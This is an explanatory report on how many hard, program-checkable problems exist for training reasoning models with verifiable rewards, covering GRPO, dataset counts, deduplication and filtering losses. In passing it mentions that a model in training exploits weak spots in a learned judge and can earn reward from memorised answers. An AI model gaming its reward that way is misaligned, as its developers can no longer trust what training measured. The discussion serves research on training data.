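# The supply of hard, checkable problems for training AI: how many exist, what new ones cost, and whether they are running out

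## What a hard checkable problem is and why AI training needs it

A checkable problem is one whose answer a computer program can mark right or wrong. A competition question with a single numerical answer is checkable, and so is a request to write software if someone has written tests for it. AI companies use large numbers of these problems to train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to work through long chains of reasoning. The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it spread quickly after OpenAI used it for its o1 model in 2024.

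People wrote most of the good problems, usually for students and contestants, though more recently AI companies have paid for them. In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. The two describe making new problems as a key bottleneck, because extra computing power risks going to waste if the model has nothing suitable to practise on. Some of their interviewees sell problems for a living, so the claim deserves a little caution. It can be tested with numbers, but that requires a clear idea of what "suitable" means, which comes from looking at a single step of training.

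### One problem, eight attempts

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a three-hour contest of 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The first problem of the second 2026 paper is to add up the tenth terms of all sequences of whole numbers that start at 4, change by a fixed step and include both 24 and 34. LIVE by Po-Shen Loh's *2026 AIME II Problems* reproduces it with a solution. The step must divide both 20 (the distance from 4 to 24) and 30 (the distance from 4 to 34), so it is 1, 2, 5 or 10. The tenth term is nine steps after the first, so the possible tenth terms are 13, 22, 49 and 94, which add up to 178.

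The strongest models of late 2026 would solve this problem easily, so this example uses a small, fairly weak model in training. Its prompt contains the problem and an instruction about form, such as putting the final answer in a box. The model then writes several attempts at a full solution, called rollouts, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes using 16 rollouts per problem to train its reasoning model. This example uses eight. Three end in 178. Two end in 94 because the model counted only the largest step, and two end in 165 because it left out the step of 1. The last one hits the length limit before it reaches an answer.

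A program called the verifier then compares the answer in each rollout's box with 178. It gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. This kind of verifier ignores the reasoning, so a rollout that reached 178 through two mistakes that cancel out would also get 1. The pass rate is the share of rollouts that the verifier marks correct, here 3/8, or 37.5%.

The update follows. The training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes, so that attempts like the good ones become more likely. A widely used recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). As Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, explains, it judges each rollout only against the others in its group. In the simplest version, the group-relative advantage of rollout i is

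A_i = r_i − mean(r)

where r_i is the reward of that rollout and mean(r) is the average reward of the group. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger number means a stronger push. The weak model's three successes give the middle row below. The other two rows show the same sum for a model that always solves the problem and for one that never does.

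| Right answers out of 8 | mean(r) | Advantage of each right rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout | Sum of advantages, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | (none) | 0 |
| 3 | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | 3.75 |
| 0 | 0 | (none) | 0 | 0 |

If all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, each one scores exactly the average. The model has spent computing time on eight full attempts, but comparing them gives no reason to favour one over another. Koyluoglu writes that eight wrong answers "change no parameter", which is slightly too strong. Many versions of GRPO include a second term that keeps the model close to an earlier copy of itself, and that term can still change parameters, though it carries no information about the problem.

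DeepSeek's version also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, a measure of how much they vary. The middle row then becomes about +1.29 and −0.77. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* is better known, but *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) leaves out the division on the grounds that it inflates the weight of a rare success. A single right answer among eight gets an advantage of 2.65 with the division and 0.875 without it. The choice hardly matters when counting problems, because a group whose answers are all right or all wrong yields zero either way.

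However, this boundary depends on chance. If the model's true pass rate on a problem is p and the group has G rollouts, the chance that all of them pass or all of them fail is p^G + (1−p)^G. With eight rollouts, that is under 1% for a problem the model solves half the time, 43% for one it solves nine times in ten, and 85% for one it solves once in fifty. Doubling the group to 16 lowers the last two figures to about 19% and 72%. A developer can therefore get some training signal from very easy or very hard problems by running more attempts, but not from problems where p is zero.

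For training, a problem is therefore hard relative to a particular model. The useful problems are the learnable ones, which a given model solves in some rollouts and fails in others under a given length limit. The definition includes the length limit because it can affect the result. The eighth rollout above, for example, might have reached 178 with more room. *MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition and reports that roughly 88% of a large collection of mathematics problems fell outside it for the model being trained. A problem can become learnable or stop being learnable as training goes on, so one that gives zero advantage now may still be useful later.

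### What a program can check

Developers could have a second AI model, trained on human preferences, score the answers, as they do for open-ended requests such as creative writing, where no program can determine what is correct. But such a judge only approximates what people want, and a model in training tends to find its weak spots, so DeepSeek did not use learned judges for its reasoning problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that a program returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, but the task has to be one that a program can check.

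Most checks are of three kinds. The simplest compares a short answer with a reference answer, using algebra software where needed so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as equal. For code, the verifier runs the submitted program against a set of tests. For formal mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean or Isabelle accepts a proof written in its own formal language only if every step follows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists database lookups for factual questions and the final result for games.

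None of these is foolproof. A wrong program can pass an incomplete set of tests, and building a thorough set takes work. The programming-contest sites that DeepSeek drew on do not publish their official tests, so DeepSeek had a model write candidate tests, discarded those that known correct solutions failed, and kept a selection that caught known incorrect solutions. A contest problem from a website is therefore checkable only once someone supplies a verifier.

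The AIME problem meets the three requirements that *Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025) sets for its large collection of mathematics problems for this kind of training. Each problem must have one correct answer, and that answer must be hard to guess and must be a number or formula that software can compare.

Multiple-choice questions are easy to guess. Albalak and colleagues put the chance of guessing correctly at 25 to 50%. This is a bigger problem under GRPO than those odds suggest. If a model picks at random among four options, a group of eight answers will contain both right and wrong ones about 90% of the time, and the update will then reinforce whatever reasoning preceded the lucky guesses. Eight random guesses at an AIME answer would include the right one less than 1% of the time. DeepSeek still used multiple-choice science questions, so the format is a handicap but does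 not rule a question out. Questions in several parts pose a different problem, since simple right-or-wrong marking works poorly for an answer that gets two parts out of three right.

Proofs in ordinary prose are the most serious loss, because they make up much of advanced mathematics. A proof can be written in many valid ways, and no simple program can tell a valid proof from a plausible one with a gap. DeepSeek excluded such proofs, as did Albalak and colleagues. Translating a problem into the language of a proof checker lets a program check the proof, but if the translation is wrong, the checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

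What counts as checkable is also changing. Barber and Denain report that a language model sometimes grades commissioned tasks using a written list of criteria. This lets developers train on work such as spreadsheets and reports, but it brings back some of the weaknesses of a learned judge.

### Why Go never ran short of problems

The supply of problems was not a concern for earlier AI systems that learned by trial and error. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero mastered the board game Go without studying any human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe how it began with random moves and played against itself, becoming slightly stronger with each round of training and so facing a stronger opponent in the next. It played 25,000 games per round and 4.9 million over three days, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), which attributes its speed to the positions growing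 harder as the player improved. The rules of Go determined who had won, so no separate verifier was needed. In an experiment with the card game Big 2, reported in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), training against the program's current self worked better than training against one fixed strategy, which suggests that a changing opponent matters. A list of competition problems resembles the fixed strategy, because once a model can solve them all, someone has to write harder ones. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) likewise describes language models as dependent on prompts that come mostly from people and are limited in both number and difficulty.

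### From raw stock to usable stock

Competitions, from national contests up to the international olympiads, supply many of the best existing problems. School and university exams supply larger numbers of easier ones, and textbooks supply exercises. Programming sites such as Codeforces and LeetCode host contest problems, and public software projects record real bugs along with the tests that a fix must pass. The newest source is problems written to order by specialist start-ups, older data suppliers such as Surge and Mercor, and the AI companies' own staff.

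Everything that one could collect from these places, before any filtering, is the raw stock. Estimating what it is worth for training means taking away five kinds of loss:

usable stock = raw stock − duplicates − uncheckable problems − problems with wrong answers − contaminated problems − problems that are not learnable

Duplicates include semantic duplicates, which repeat a problem in other words or with other numbers. Contaminated problems have already appeared in the model's training data, so a model that has memorized "178" can get the reward without reasoning. Wrong reference answers are hard to find because they make a problem look like one the model can't solve. If the answer key for the AIME problem said 187 instead of 178, the verifier would fail every correct rollout.

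Many problems have more than one defect, so adding up loss rates that researchers measured separately on the full collection would count some problems more than once. Each rate has to apply to what the previous step left, so errors in the rates compound. To use invented figures, if each of the five steps removes half of what remains, 31 of 1,000 raw problems are left. If each removes 40%, 78 are left. A modest disagreement about every step therefore changes the result by a factor of 2.5, which is a good reason to treat any single estimate of the usable stock as rough.

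Unlike the first three deductions, such as the one for duplicates, the final deduction, for problems that aren't learnable, depends on the model being trained. For a stronger model, more of the easy problems will be useless, but some of the hardest will become learnable. An estimate of the usable stock therefore needs to name the model it applies to.

Whether a stock of problems is large or small depends on how fast training uses it up. DeepSeek trained R1 on some tens of thousands of checkable problems, and a run can use each problem several times. The number of uses per problem is called the reuse factor. A run with 100,000 problem slots and a reuse factor of 10 needs 10,000 distinct problems. A shortage of old problems matters much less if companies can buy new ones for less than they already spend on the computing needed to train on them.

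## How many problems have been published

AI developers can download roughly 1.4 million distinct problems written by people. The advertised sizes of the main collections add up to more than four times that, because the collections share many of the same problems. Most of the 1.4 million are school or textbook exercises. The hard ones probably number between 150,000 and 400,000, and the main contests add only a few thousand a year. All of these figures are estimates, and the range for hard problems is the least certain because it depends on how "hard" is defined.

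### Mathematics

Mathematics has the best records. For *Big-Math*, Albalak and colleagues pooled 643,374 problems from open collections and listed the original size of each source.

| Source | Problems | Origin | Level | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese school exams | 276,554 | Exam papers on the web | School | Inside worked solutions |
| Orca-Math | 153,314 | A language model | Primary school | Written by a model |
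| Olympiad sites | 150,563 | Websites about international-level contests | Mixed, up to olympiad | Inside worked solutions |
| Art of Problem Solving forum | 30,192 | Posts by contest students | Contest | Inside users' solutions |
| MATH | 12,000 | Contests and textbooks | High school | Listed separately |
| GSM8K | 7,473 | Crowd workers | Primary school | Listed separately |
| HARP | 4,780 | US national contests | Contest | Listed separately |
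| Omni-MATH | 4,428 | 39 contest websites | Olympiad | Listed separately |
| AMC and AIME | 4,070 | US national contests | Contest | Inside worked solutions |

The problems from school exams, Orca-Math, olympiad sites, forum posts, GSM8K, the AMC and the AIME all came from NuminaMath, an open collection of about 860,000 problems. Its makers gathered exam papers and forum discussions, turned scanned pages into text and translated the problems into English, according to *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026).

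The forum count depends heavily on which posts are collected. Art of Problem Solving (AoPS) is a website where students prepare for contests, and NuminaMath includes only its posts with plenty of mathematical typesetting and a clearly marked answer. To test mathematical search engines, *SABER-Math* (Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 150,000 problems with solutions from the same forum, five times as many as NuminaMath kept. It added about 35,000 from national and international competitions and about 115,000 from the olympiad part of a newer NuminaMath release. Removing 17,000 near-identical copies left 283,000. This is probably the most useful single count of competition-style mathematics problems, although a forum solution does not always contain an answer that a program can compare with a model's.

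Two larger figures are for raw collections of questions. For *Light-R1*, Wen, Cai and colleagues (2025) collected about a million mathematics questions from every source they could find. For *DeepMath-103K*, He, Liang and colleagues (2025) started with 2,869,000 from NuminaMath and Math Stack Exchange, a site where people ask each other for help. Many of those entries are not problems in the usual sense. In one, a user asks how many routes cross a 20-by-20 grid, mentions a programming puzzle and asks for an explanation of a formula. He and colleagues kept 95,000 questions that were hard and had a checkable answer, about 3% of the pool, and added 8,000 easier ones from another set.

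### Science and programming

University textbooks supply the largest science collection, TextbookReasoning. *MegaScience* (Fan, Wang and Liu, 2025) built it by using a language model to extract questions and answers from 12,800 books, then removing duplicates, defective items and questions that also appear in common tests. *SCP-116K* (Lu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) extracted problems and solutions from higher-education science material in a similar way. A follow-up dataset, EricLu's *SCP-378K*, appears to be larger, but its listing on the data-sharing site Hugging Face gives only a size range of 100,000 to a million.

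Programming collections are much smaller. CodeContests, a widely used set of contest problems, had 13,610 problems. *CodeContests+* (2025) kept 11,690 of them after dropping items such as April Fools' Day jokes and problems that need a picture. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) counts 3,011 free problems on LeetCode, a site for practising job-interview questions. *Scaling Data Difficulty* (2026) describes a newer set, MicroCoder, with 13,300 problems left after filtering for quality and difficulty. *A-ProS* (2026) uses 167 problems from 14 years of the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the hardest contest in the field.

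| Collection | Problems | Origin | Level | Answers or tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextbookReasoning | 651,840 | 12,800 textbooks | University | Answers, edited by a model |
| SCP-116K | 116,756 | Higher-education science material | University | Worked solutions |
| CodeContests | 13,610 | Codeforces and other contest sites | Contest | Tests |
| MicroCoder | 13,300 | AIZU, AtCoder, Kattis, CodeChef and others | Contest | Up to 15 tests per problem |
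| LeetCode, free part | 3,011 | LeetCode | 765 easy, 1,526 medium, 720 hard | The site runs its own tests |
| ICPC World Finals, 2011–2024 | 167 | Official archive | Top student teams | The judging site runs hidden tests |

The four programming sets in the table add up to about 30,000 problems. This is only a rough estimate of how many programming problems have been published, because some problems probably appear in more than one set and the sum leaves out other sets of contest problems, such as TACO.

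TextbookReasoning is mostly mathematics, which accounts for 424,714 of its questions, or 65%. Physics has 41,443 and chemistry 32,157. Few of the questions are demanding. Fan and colleagues extracted questions under two standards, and the stricter one required several steps of reasoning and a complete solution in the book. Only 25,483 of the 945,683 question-and-answer pairs they first extracted met the stricter standard. This count somewhat understates the number of hard questions, because textbooks often leave out the solutions to their hardest exercises.

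### Why the totals cannot be added

Adding up the datasets' headline sizes counts many problems more than once. *Big-Math*'s sources, NuminaMath, the *Light-R1* and *DeepMath-103K* pools, *SABER-Math*, TextbookReasoning and SCP-116K total about 6.4 million, but NuminaMath enters that sum at least four times, once under its own name and again inside *Big-Math*, *DeepMath-103K* and *SABER-Math*. Much of *Light-R1* comes from it too. Of the 79,439 questions left after *Light-R1*'s first round of filtering, 58,224 (73%) came from a dataset built on NuminaMath.

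Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, give the strongest evidence that this is normal. They collected the datasets that researchers commonly use for RLVR, and the older datasets behind them, then went through them in order of release, matching questions by their exact text to find where each one first appeared. When a question had no exact match, they searched for similar wording and checked the candidates by hand. They traced more than 99.7% of 1,450,827 questions to 20 original sources, and concluded that few datasets had added anything new.

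Developers who train on these sets therefore use mostly the same problems. For example, the phone maker vivo took its reinforcement-learning mathematics problems from four open sets, including NuminaMath and DeepScaleR, according to vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025). DeepScaleR has about 40,000 problems, which come from past olympiads and other contests, according to *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). After removing duplicates and filtering by difficulty and answer length, vivo had 50,000 mathematics problems.

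Collections built from different sources also overlap. Albalak and colleagues flagged 7,694 of the 12,000 MATH problems as closely matching problems elsewhere in their pool. They deliberately set a strict threshold for overlap, so some of these are similar but not duplicates. Alshammari and colleagues (2026) took the olympiad problems in *MathNet* from official national booklets, but found that Omni-MATH already had one of them, a 2023 Balkan olympiad problem, from an AoPS discussion. Reformatting old problems can also make them look new. NuminaMath-LEAN, a version for the proof checker Lean, has 104,155 entries. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) trains on only 21,251 of them, mainly because the rest lack a simple numerical answer.

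Machine-written problems inflate the totals further. Orca-Math's 153,314 questions make up 24% of the pool behind *Big-Math*, and about 44% of NuminaMath's 860,000 problems are machine-written. Six of NuminaMath's sources, including Orca-Math, are also in *Big-Math* and contain 622,166 problems. The remaining 238,000 or so come from two other machine-written sets and a copy of MATH, which has at most 12,500 problems, so at least 225,000 of them are machine-written. Adding Orca-Math brings the total to about 380,000. Such problems may still be useful for training, but counting them overstates how many problems people have written.

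A better estimate counts each kind of source once and leaves out the machine-written sets.

| Part of the stock | Problems |
|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, from *SABER-Math* | 283,000 |
| Chinese school exams | 276,554 |
| *DeepMath-103K* problems absent from six comparable sets | 82,810 |
| TextbookReasoning | 651,840 |
| SCP-116K | 116,756 |
| Programming | 30,000 |
| Total | 1,440,960 |

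This table omits MATH, HARP, Omni-MATH and the AMC and AIME set because the competition figure probably covers most of them, and GSM8K because it is small and very easy. The total could be too high, since TextbookReasoning and SCP-116K may share some books and none of the counts excludes every reworded duplicate. It would be higher if it included the forum questions that He and colleagues discarded. Subtracting NuminaMath's 860,000 problems from their starting pool leaves about two million questions from Math Stack Exchange, many of them easy or without a definite answer.

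Huang and colleagues' total of 1.45 million is almost the same, but this is partly a coincidence, because they count reworded copies as separate questions and cover a different selection of datasets.

### The hard part

School exams and textbook exercises make up most of the 1.44 million problems. Labels such as "olympiad" are a poor guide to how many of the rest are hard. He et al. had a language model rate problems on a difficulty scale based on guidelines from AoPS (Art of Problem Solving). Their own set runs from level 3 to level 9, but NuminaMath is heavily concentrated in levels 1 to 5, even though 150,563 of its problems come from olympiad sites.

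Archives of individual contests are also small. *PaCoRe* (2026), a paper on a reasoning model, collected every past problem it could get from eleven US contests, including AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), about 8,400 in total.

Codeforces rates its programming problems by difficulty. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) sorts the usable Codeforces problems in CodeContests by topic and rating. If each problem appears under only one topic, the total is 7,170, of which 3,156 (44%) are rated above 1900, the paper's threshold for "hard". Programming has a much larger share of hard problems than mathematics, but far fewer problems overall.

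A cautious count of hard problems includes only the 35,000 from official competitions in *SABER-Math*, the 82,810 from *DeepMath-103K*, the 25,483 textbook questions that met the strict standard, and 3,876 hard problems from Codeforces and LeetCode. These add up to about 147,000, or 10% of the total. Counting all 283,000 competition problems as hard, instead of only the 35,000, raises this to about 395,000, or 27%. The true number is probably closer to the lower figure, given how NuminaMath scored, but no one seems to have rated the full AoPS collection in the same way.

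Both counts use difficulty for people, or a model's guess at it, so they are not counts of learnable problems.

### New problems each year

Contest output is fairly easy to estimate because contests produce new problems on a regular schedule. The largest group is national olympiads and the tests that countries use to choose their teams for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *MathNet* has 30,676 problems from 47 countries and lists the years it covers for each. Those periods add up to 871 country-years, which gives an average of about 35 problems per country per year. At that rate, the 46 countries other than the Soviet Union now produce about 1,600 problems a year. The true figure would be higher if *MathNet* is missing years within the listed periods, but the estimate is also inflated by the international contests in the dataset.

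For the American contests, *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* has 121 AMC problems from three years and 90 from AIME. *TreeAdv* (2026) gives counts for university-run tournaments, including those at Brown (BRUMO) and Carnegie Mellon (CMIMC). The figures for Codeforces and LeetCode are rougher, based on the assumptions that Codeforces holds 80 rounds a year with seven new problems each and that each of LeetCode's weekly and fortnightly contests has four problems.

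| Contest | Arithmetic | New problems a year |
|---|---|---|
| National olympiads and team selection tests | 35 × 46 | 1,610 |
| AMC | 121 ÷ 3 | 40 |
| CMIMC | 4 rounds × 10 | 40 |
| AIME | 2 papers × 15 | 30 |
| HMMT, subject rounds | 3 rounds × 10 | 30 |
| BRUMO | 2 rounds × 15 | 30 |
| IMO | 1 contest × 6 | 6 |
| Codeforces | 80 rounds × 7 | 560 |
| LeetCode | 78 contests × 4 | 312 |
| ICPC World Finals | 167 ÷ 14 | 12 |
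| Total | | 2,670 |

*MathNet* already includes AMC, AIME, HMMT and the IMO, so the table counts about a hundred problems twice. But it omits more than it double-counts. About 110 countries now send teams to the IMO, and including the 64 or so that *MathNet* lacks, at the same rate per country, would add 2,240 problems. That estimate is generous because many of these countries run smaller programmes. Allowing another 1,000 for other programming sites and 300 for other student tournaments brings the total to a little over 6,000.

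Contests therefore add around 3,000 to 6,000 problems a year, or between 1% and 4% of the existing hard problems. Many olympiad problems ask for a proof, so the number with a checkable answer is lower. DeepSeek used some tens of thousands of problems to train R1, and at this rate contests would take several years to produce that many. School exams and new textbooks surely add more problems than contests do, but strong models have been able to solve most problems at that level for some time.

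### What the public count misses

Some researchers already describe the supply as running low. Lu and colleagues write in *MagicBeanStalk* that good human problems are getting harder to find "as we run out of internet data", and He and colleagues expect the "eventual exhaustion of common resources". Both groups were introducing an alternative, so they had some reason to stress the shortage. The results of He and colleagues suggest that well-formatted sources will run out first. They found nearly 83,000 problems in messy forum discussions that the other sets lacked. They spent $138,000 on fees for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and used 127,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, or about $1.45 and 1.3 chip-hours for each of the 95,000 hard problems they kept.

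Web counts also leave out printed problems. The *MathNet* problems come from 1,595 official booklets in 17 languages, totaling more than 25,000 pages. Navid Safaei, a project member, had collected a large part of the archive at olympiads since 2006 and scanned many of the booklets by hand. The collection still has gaps, with only one year each for Moldova and the Philippines, and three for Poland. More scanning would turn up more problems, but a country's complete olympiad archive probably holds hundreds or a few thousand, so scanning is unlikely to multiply the supply of hard problems.

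Books could add far more in raw numbers. Fan and colleagues left out books whose records marked them as restricted, and their set has only 1,578 mathematics books. These yielded about 270 questions each after filtering, but only about four per book had met the strict standard at the extraction stage. At the same rates, another 10,000 mathematics books would supply 2.7 million questions, about 40,000 of which would meet that standard. This would add substantially to the supply of hard problems if developers could get the rights and the new books did not repeat the old exercises. The LeetCode count also leaves out problems behind a paywall.

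Companies' private collections are the largest unknown. *Light-R1* disclosed 3,877 questions from an in-house set, about 5% of its filtered data, and the MicroCoder paper describes its AIZU and AtCoder problems as privately collected. These amounts are modest, but the leading AI companies operate on a larger scale. They can pay experts to write problems and have little reason to publish them, so their collections could be much larger than these disclosures suggest.

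## Removing duplicates, uncheckable questions and wrong answers

Cleaning a collection of mathematics problems for training usually removes most of it. In the fullest account, Albalak and colleagues gathered 643,374 problems and kept 204,112. Excluding the machine-written Orca-Math set, they kept about 121,000 of 490,000, or a quarter. The number of problems from olympiad sites fell from 150,563 to 33,485. Many of the discarded items were useless, but some were good problems that the filters could not distinguish from bad ones. The number left therefore depends partly on how cautious the researchers chose to be.

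| Stage | Problems |
|---|---|
| Collected | 643,374 |
| Left after cleaning each source separately | 463,426 |
| Left after filtering the whole pool | 204,112 |
| Rewritten from multiple choice and added back | 47,010 |
| Final dataset | 251,122 |

### Near-copies within a source

The first round of cleaning removed 179,948 problems, or 28%. Nearly all of them came from the NuminaMath sets, where Albalak and colleagues removed near-copies within each set and every problem whose solution did not contain exactly one boxed answer. They also dropped 625 US contest problems because each contained code for drawing a diagram, which a text model would not see as a picture.

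They found the near-copies with MinHash, a method for estimating how much text two problems share. It breaks each problem into short overlapping pieces, such as every run of three words. The similarity of problems A and B is then

J(A, B) = pieces found in both ÷ distinct pieces found in either

"Find the sum of the prime factors of 2010" has seven overlapping three-word pieces. Changing 2010 to 2030 alters only the last piece, so the two versions share six of their eight distinct pieces, and their Jaccard similarity is J = 6/8 = 0.75.

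Calculating J for every pair in a set the size of the Chinese school exams would take about 38 billion calculations, so MinHash estimates it with less computation. A hash function turns each piece of a problem into a number that looks random, and the program stores only the smallest number for each problem. The chance that two problems have the same smallest number equals J. Albalak and colleagues used 128 hash functions, so the smallest numbers for the two prime-factor questions would match on about 96 of them. A second technique sorts problems with similar stored numbers into the same bucket, and the program compares only problems that share a bucket.

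The similarity threshold for calling two problems copies was 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the set, because the filter became unreliable at lower values. With three-word pieces, the two prime-factor questions would count as copies at either threshold, although their answers are 77 and 43. But MinHash would miss the rewording "What do the primes that divide 2010 add up to?" because it shares no three-word piece with the original.

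### Copies across sources

The second round covered the whole pool and began with exact string matching, which treats two problems as copies if they are identical apart from spaces. It found 4,229 duplicates, less than 1% of the pool. Most were between Orca-Math and GSM8K, a set of primary-school problems, and about half of GSM8K seems to appear word for word elsewhere in the pool. The count is low partly because MinHash had already removed copies within each NuminaMath set, and partly because exact matching misses copies that differ by even a comma.

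SemDeDup is a method for finding semantic duplicates. A small language model turns each problem into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. The similarity of embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

A cosine similarity of 1 means the vectors representing two texts point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means the texts have little in common. Albalak and colleagues set the limit at 0.5 and flagged 27,952 problems, more than six times the number of exact duplicates.

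That number depends heavily on the similarity threshold, so a reported percentage of duplicates means little without it. They tried thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.2 and found that even the strictest could group unrelated problems, probably because short questions give the embedding little information. They settled on 0.5 because they found no remaining duplicates when they checked by hand, and accepted that some matches would be false. By contrast, when Huang and colleagues compared training problems with test questions, they counted only pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9, although they still saw many copies at around 0.8.

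A limit that is too strict removes problems that look alike but need different ideas. The risk is greatest in sets of short, standard exercises. The filter flagged nearly two-thirds of MATH but only 0.9% of the problems from the olympiad sites. The limit matters much less for the pool as a whole, because even if all 27,952 matches were false, they would make up only 6% of the 439,262 problems that Albalak and colleagues removed.

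### Questions that a program cannot mark

Multiple-choice questions, questions in several parts and proofs caused far larger losses.

| Filter | Problems matched | From olympiad sites |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 117,018 | 12,688 |
| Several parts | 87,984 | 22,116 |
| Proof | 40,509 | 30,357 |
| Semantic duplicate | 27,952 | 1,362 |
| Yes or no | 5,375 | 4,615 |
| True or false | 949 | 311 |
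| Any of these | 233,907 | 53,102 |

The filters for format combine a pattern search with a language model. The pattern search finds signs such as the options A, B, C and D in order, the words "prove that", or numbered parts. Separately, Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, classifies each question. For the three largest categories, Albalak and colleagues inspected 100 flagged and 100 unflagged problems in each round and revised the model's instructions until it caught over 98% of the questions they wanted to remove.

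Filters that aim to catch nearly every bad problem also flag good ones. The pattern search for multi-part questions flagged about 14,000 more problems in Orca-Math than the language model did, 6,500 more from the olympiad sites and 2,700 more in MATH. Problems in MATH generally have a single answer, so most of those 2,700 were probably false alarms. One of the patterns is "(1)" followed by "(2)", which might also match a question about f(1) and f(2). Albalak and colleagues say that they made their filters too strict on purpose, and they expect better filters to recover some of the lost problems.

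They did recover many of the multiple-choice questions by rewriting them. One original asked for the sum of the prime factors of 2010 and offered five options. Llama-3.1-405B, a larger model, removed the options and asked for a whole number. Rewriting doesn't always prevent guessing, because a question about which of two products is larger still has only three possible answers.

The rewriting produced 88,983 questions that passed the model's own checks. Albalak and colleagues then removed questions that neither of two Llama models could solve and questions that the smaller model always solved, which left 48,698. The remaining filters reduced this to 47,010. Huang and colleagues provide some evidence that such rewriting helps. They trained a small model on contest problems with and without it, and the average test score was higher with rewriting, at 16.4 compared with 15.0 for AMC and AIME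 problems and 14.8 compared with 14.2 for olympiad problems. These gains are small, and each comes from a single comparison.

### Why the filter counts do not add up

The six filter categories add up to 279,787 matches but cover only 233,907 problems, because a question can be both a proof and in several parts. Subtracting the category counts from the starting total of 463,426 would therefore remove some problems more than once. Subtracting the 233,907 problems instead leaves 229,519, which is still about 25,000 more than the dataset kept. Other filters, which the table omits, must have removed the rest.

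Problems that match a filter are also not always removed. The filters matched 9,714 of MATH's 12,000 problems, yet 9,257 stayed in the dataset. One likely reason is that removing duplicates leaves one copy from each group. GSM8K had 7,999 matches, more than its listed 7,473 problems, and 3,254 problems stayed. The safest figures to use are the numbers of problems before and after filtering.

| Source | Kept | Share of original | Added by rewriting |
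|---|---|---|---|
| Orca-Math | 83,215 | 54% | 1 |
| Chinese school exams | 63,609 | 23% | 35,211 |
| Olympiad sites | 33,485 | 22% | 9,019 |
| MATH | 9,257 | 77% | 48 |
| Art of Problem Solving forum | 5,740 | 19% | 853 |
| GSM8K | 3,254 | 44% | 0 |
| HARP | 2,996 | 63% | 0 |
| Omni-MATH | 2,478 | 56% | 0 |
| AMC and AIME | 78 | 2% | 1,878 |

The six filters matched 53,102 problems from the olympiad sites, less than half of the 117,078 that were removed. At least 63,976 were therefore removed for other reasons, mainly because they were near-copies, lacked a single boxed answer, or had a listed answer that no model could reproduce.

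### The trouble with asking a model to check the answers

Checking hundreds of thousands of answers by hand is impractical, so researchers often have a model attempt each problem and keep the problem if the model reaches the listed answer. Albalak and colleagues ran 64 attempts per problem with Llama-3.1-8B and five to eight with Llama-3.1-405B, about 31 million attempts in total. They kept a problem if at least one attempt by either model matched the listed answer.

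A problem can fail this test because its listed answer is wrong or because it is too hard for the model. If the answer is right and the model's pass rate is p, the chance that at least one of n attempts matches it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a pass rate of 2%, that chance is 73% with 64 attempts but only 15% with eight. A problem the model can never solve will fail regardless of the number of attempts.

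Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 problems have wrong answers and the model happens to reproduce ten of those answers. Of the 900 problems with correct answers, the model cannot solve 150. The test then discards 240 problems, of which 150, or 63%, had correct answers. The share of problems with wrong answers falls from 10% to 1.3%, but the collection loses all of its hardest problems.

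Albalak and colleagues acknowledge that their models probably could not solve the most difficult problems. They exempted HARP, Omni-MATH, MATH and GSM8K from the test because those sets list their answers separately. The exemption probably saved many problems, since the smaller Llama model could solve almost none of those in HARP or Omni-MATH. More than half of the problems in each survived, compared with about a fifth of those from the olympiad sites and the forum, though the other filters explain part of the gap.

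Some of the rejected problems may be recoverable. SynthLabs, the company where most of the *Big-Math* team worked, lists a separate set of 34,900 problems, and Albalak and colleagues warn that nobody has verified the answers. These are probably the problems that failed the solving test. The Llama models date from 2024, so repeating the test with a late-2026 model would likely recover many of them. That would help a developer training a small model, but a company training one of the strongest models would still have the original difficulty, because the problems it most needs are close to the limit of what any available model can solve.

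### What other pipelines keep

Other teams kept a much smaller share, mostly because they also filtered by difficulty. In *MIROMIND-M1*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) started with about a million problems from four public collections and kept 62,118, or about 6%. They removed proofs, non-English questions and exact copies, then found near-copies by looking for shared ten-word sequences. They also dropped any problem whose answer was longer than 20 characters, because a simple verifier often rejects a correct answer that is worded differently.

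Their last major filter had a 32-billion-parameter model attempt each problem five times, and removed the problems that the model solved every time or never. With only five attempts, a problem that the model solves nine times in ten, or once in ten, has a 59% chance of being removed, although it could still be useful for training. The 94% also overstates how much of the original material was bad, because the pool contained many copies from the start. NuminaMath supplied 896,000 of the million problems, and the other three collections draw heavily on it.

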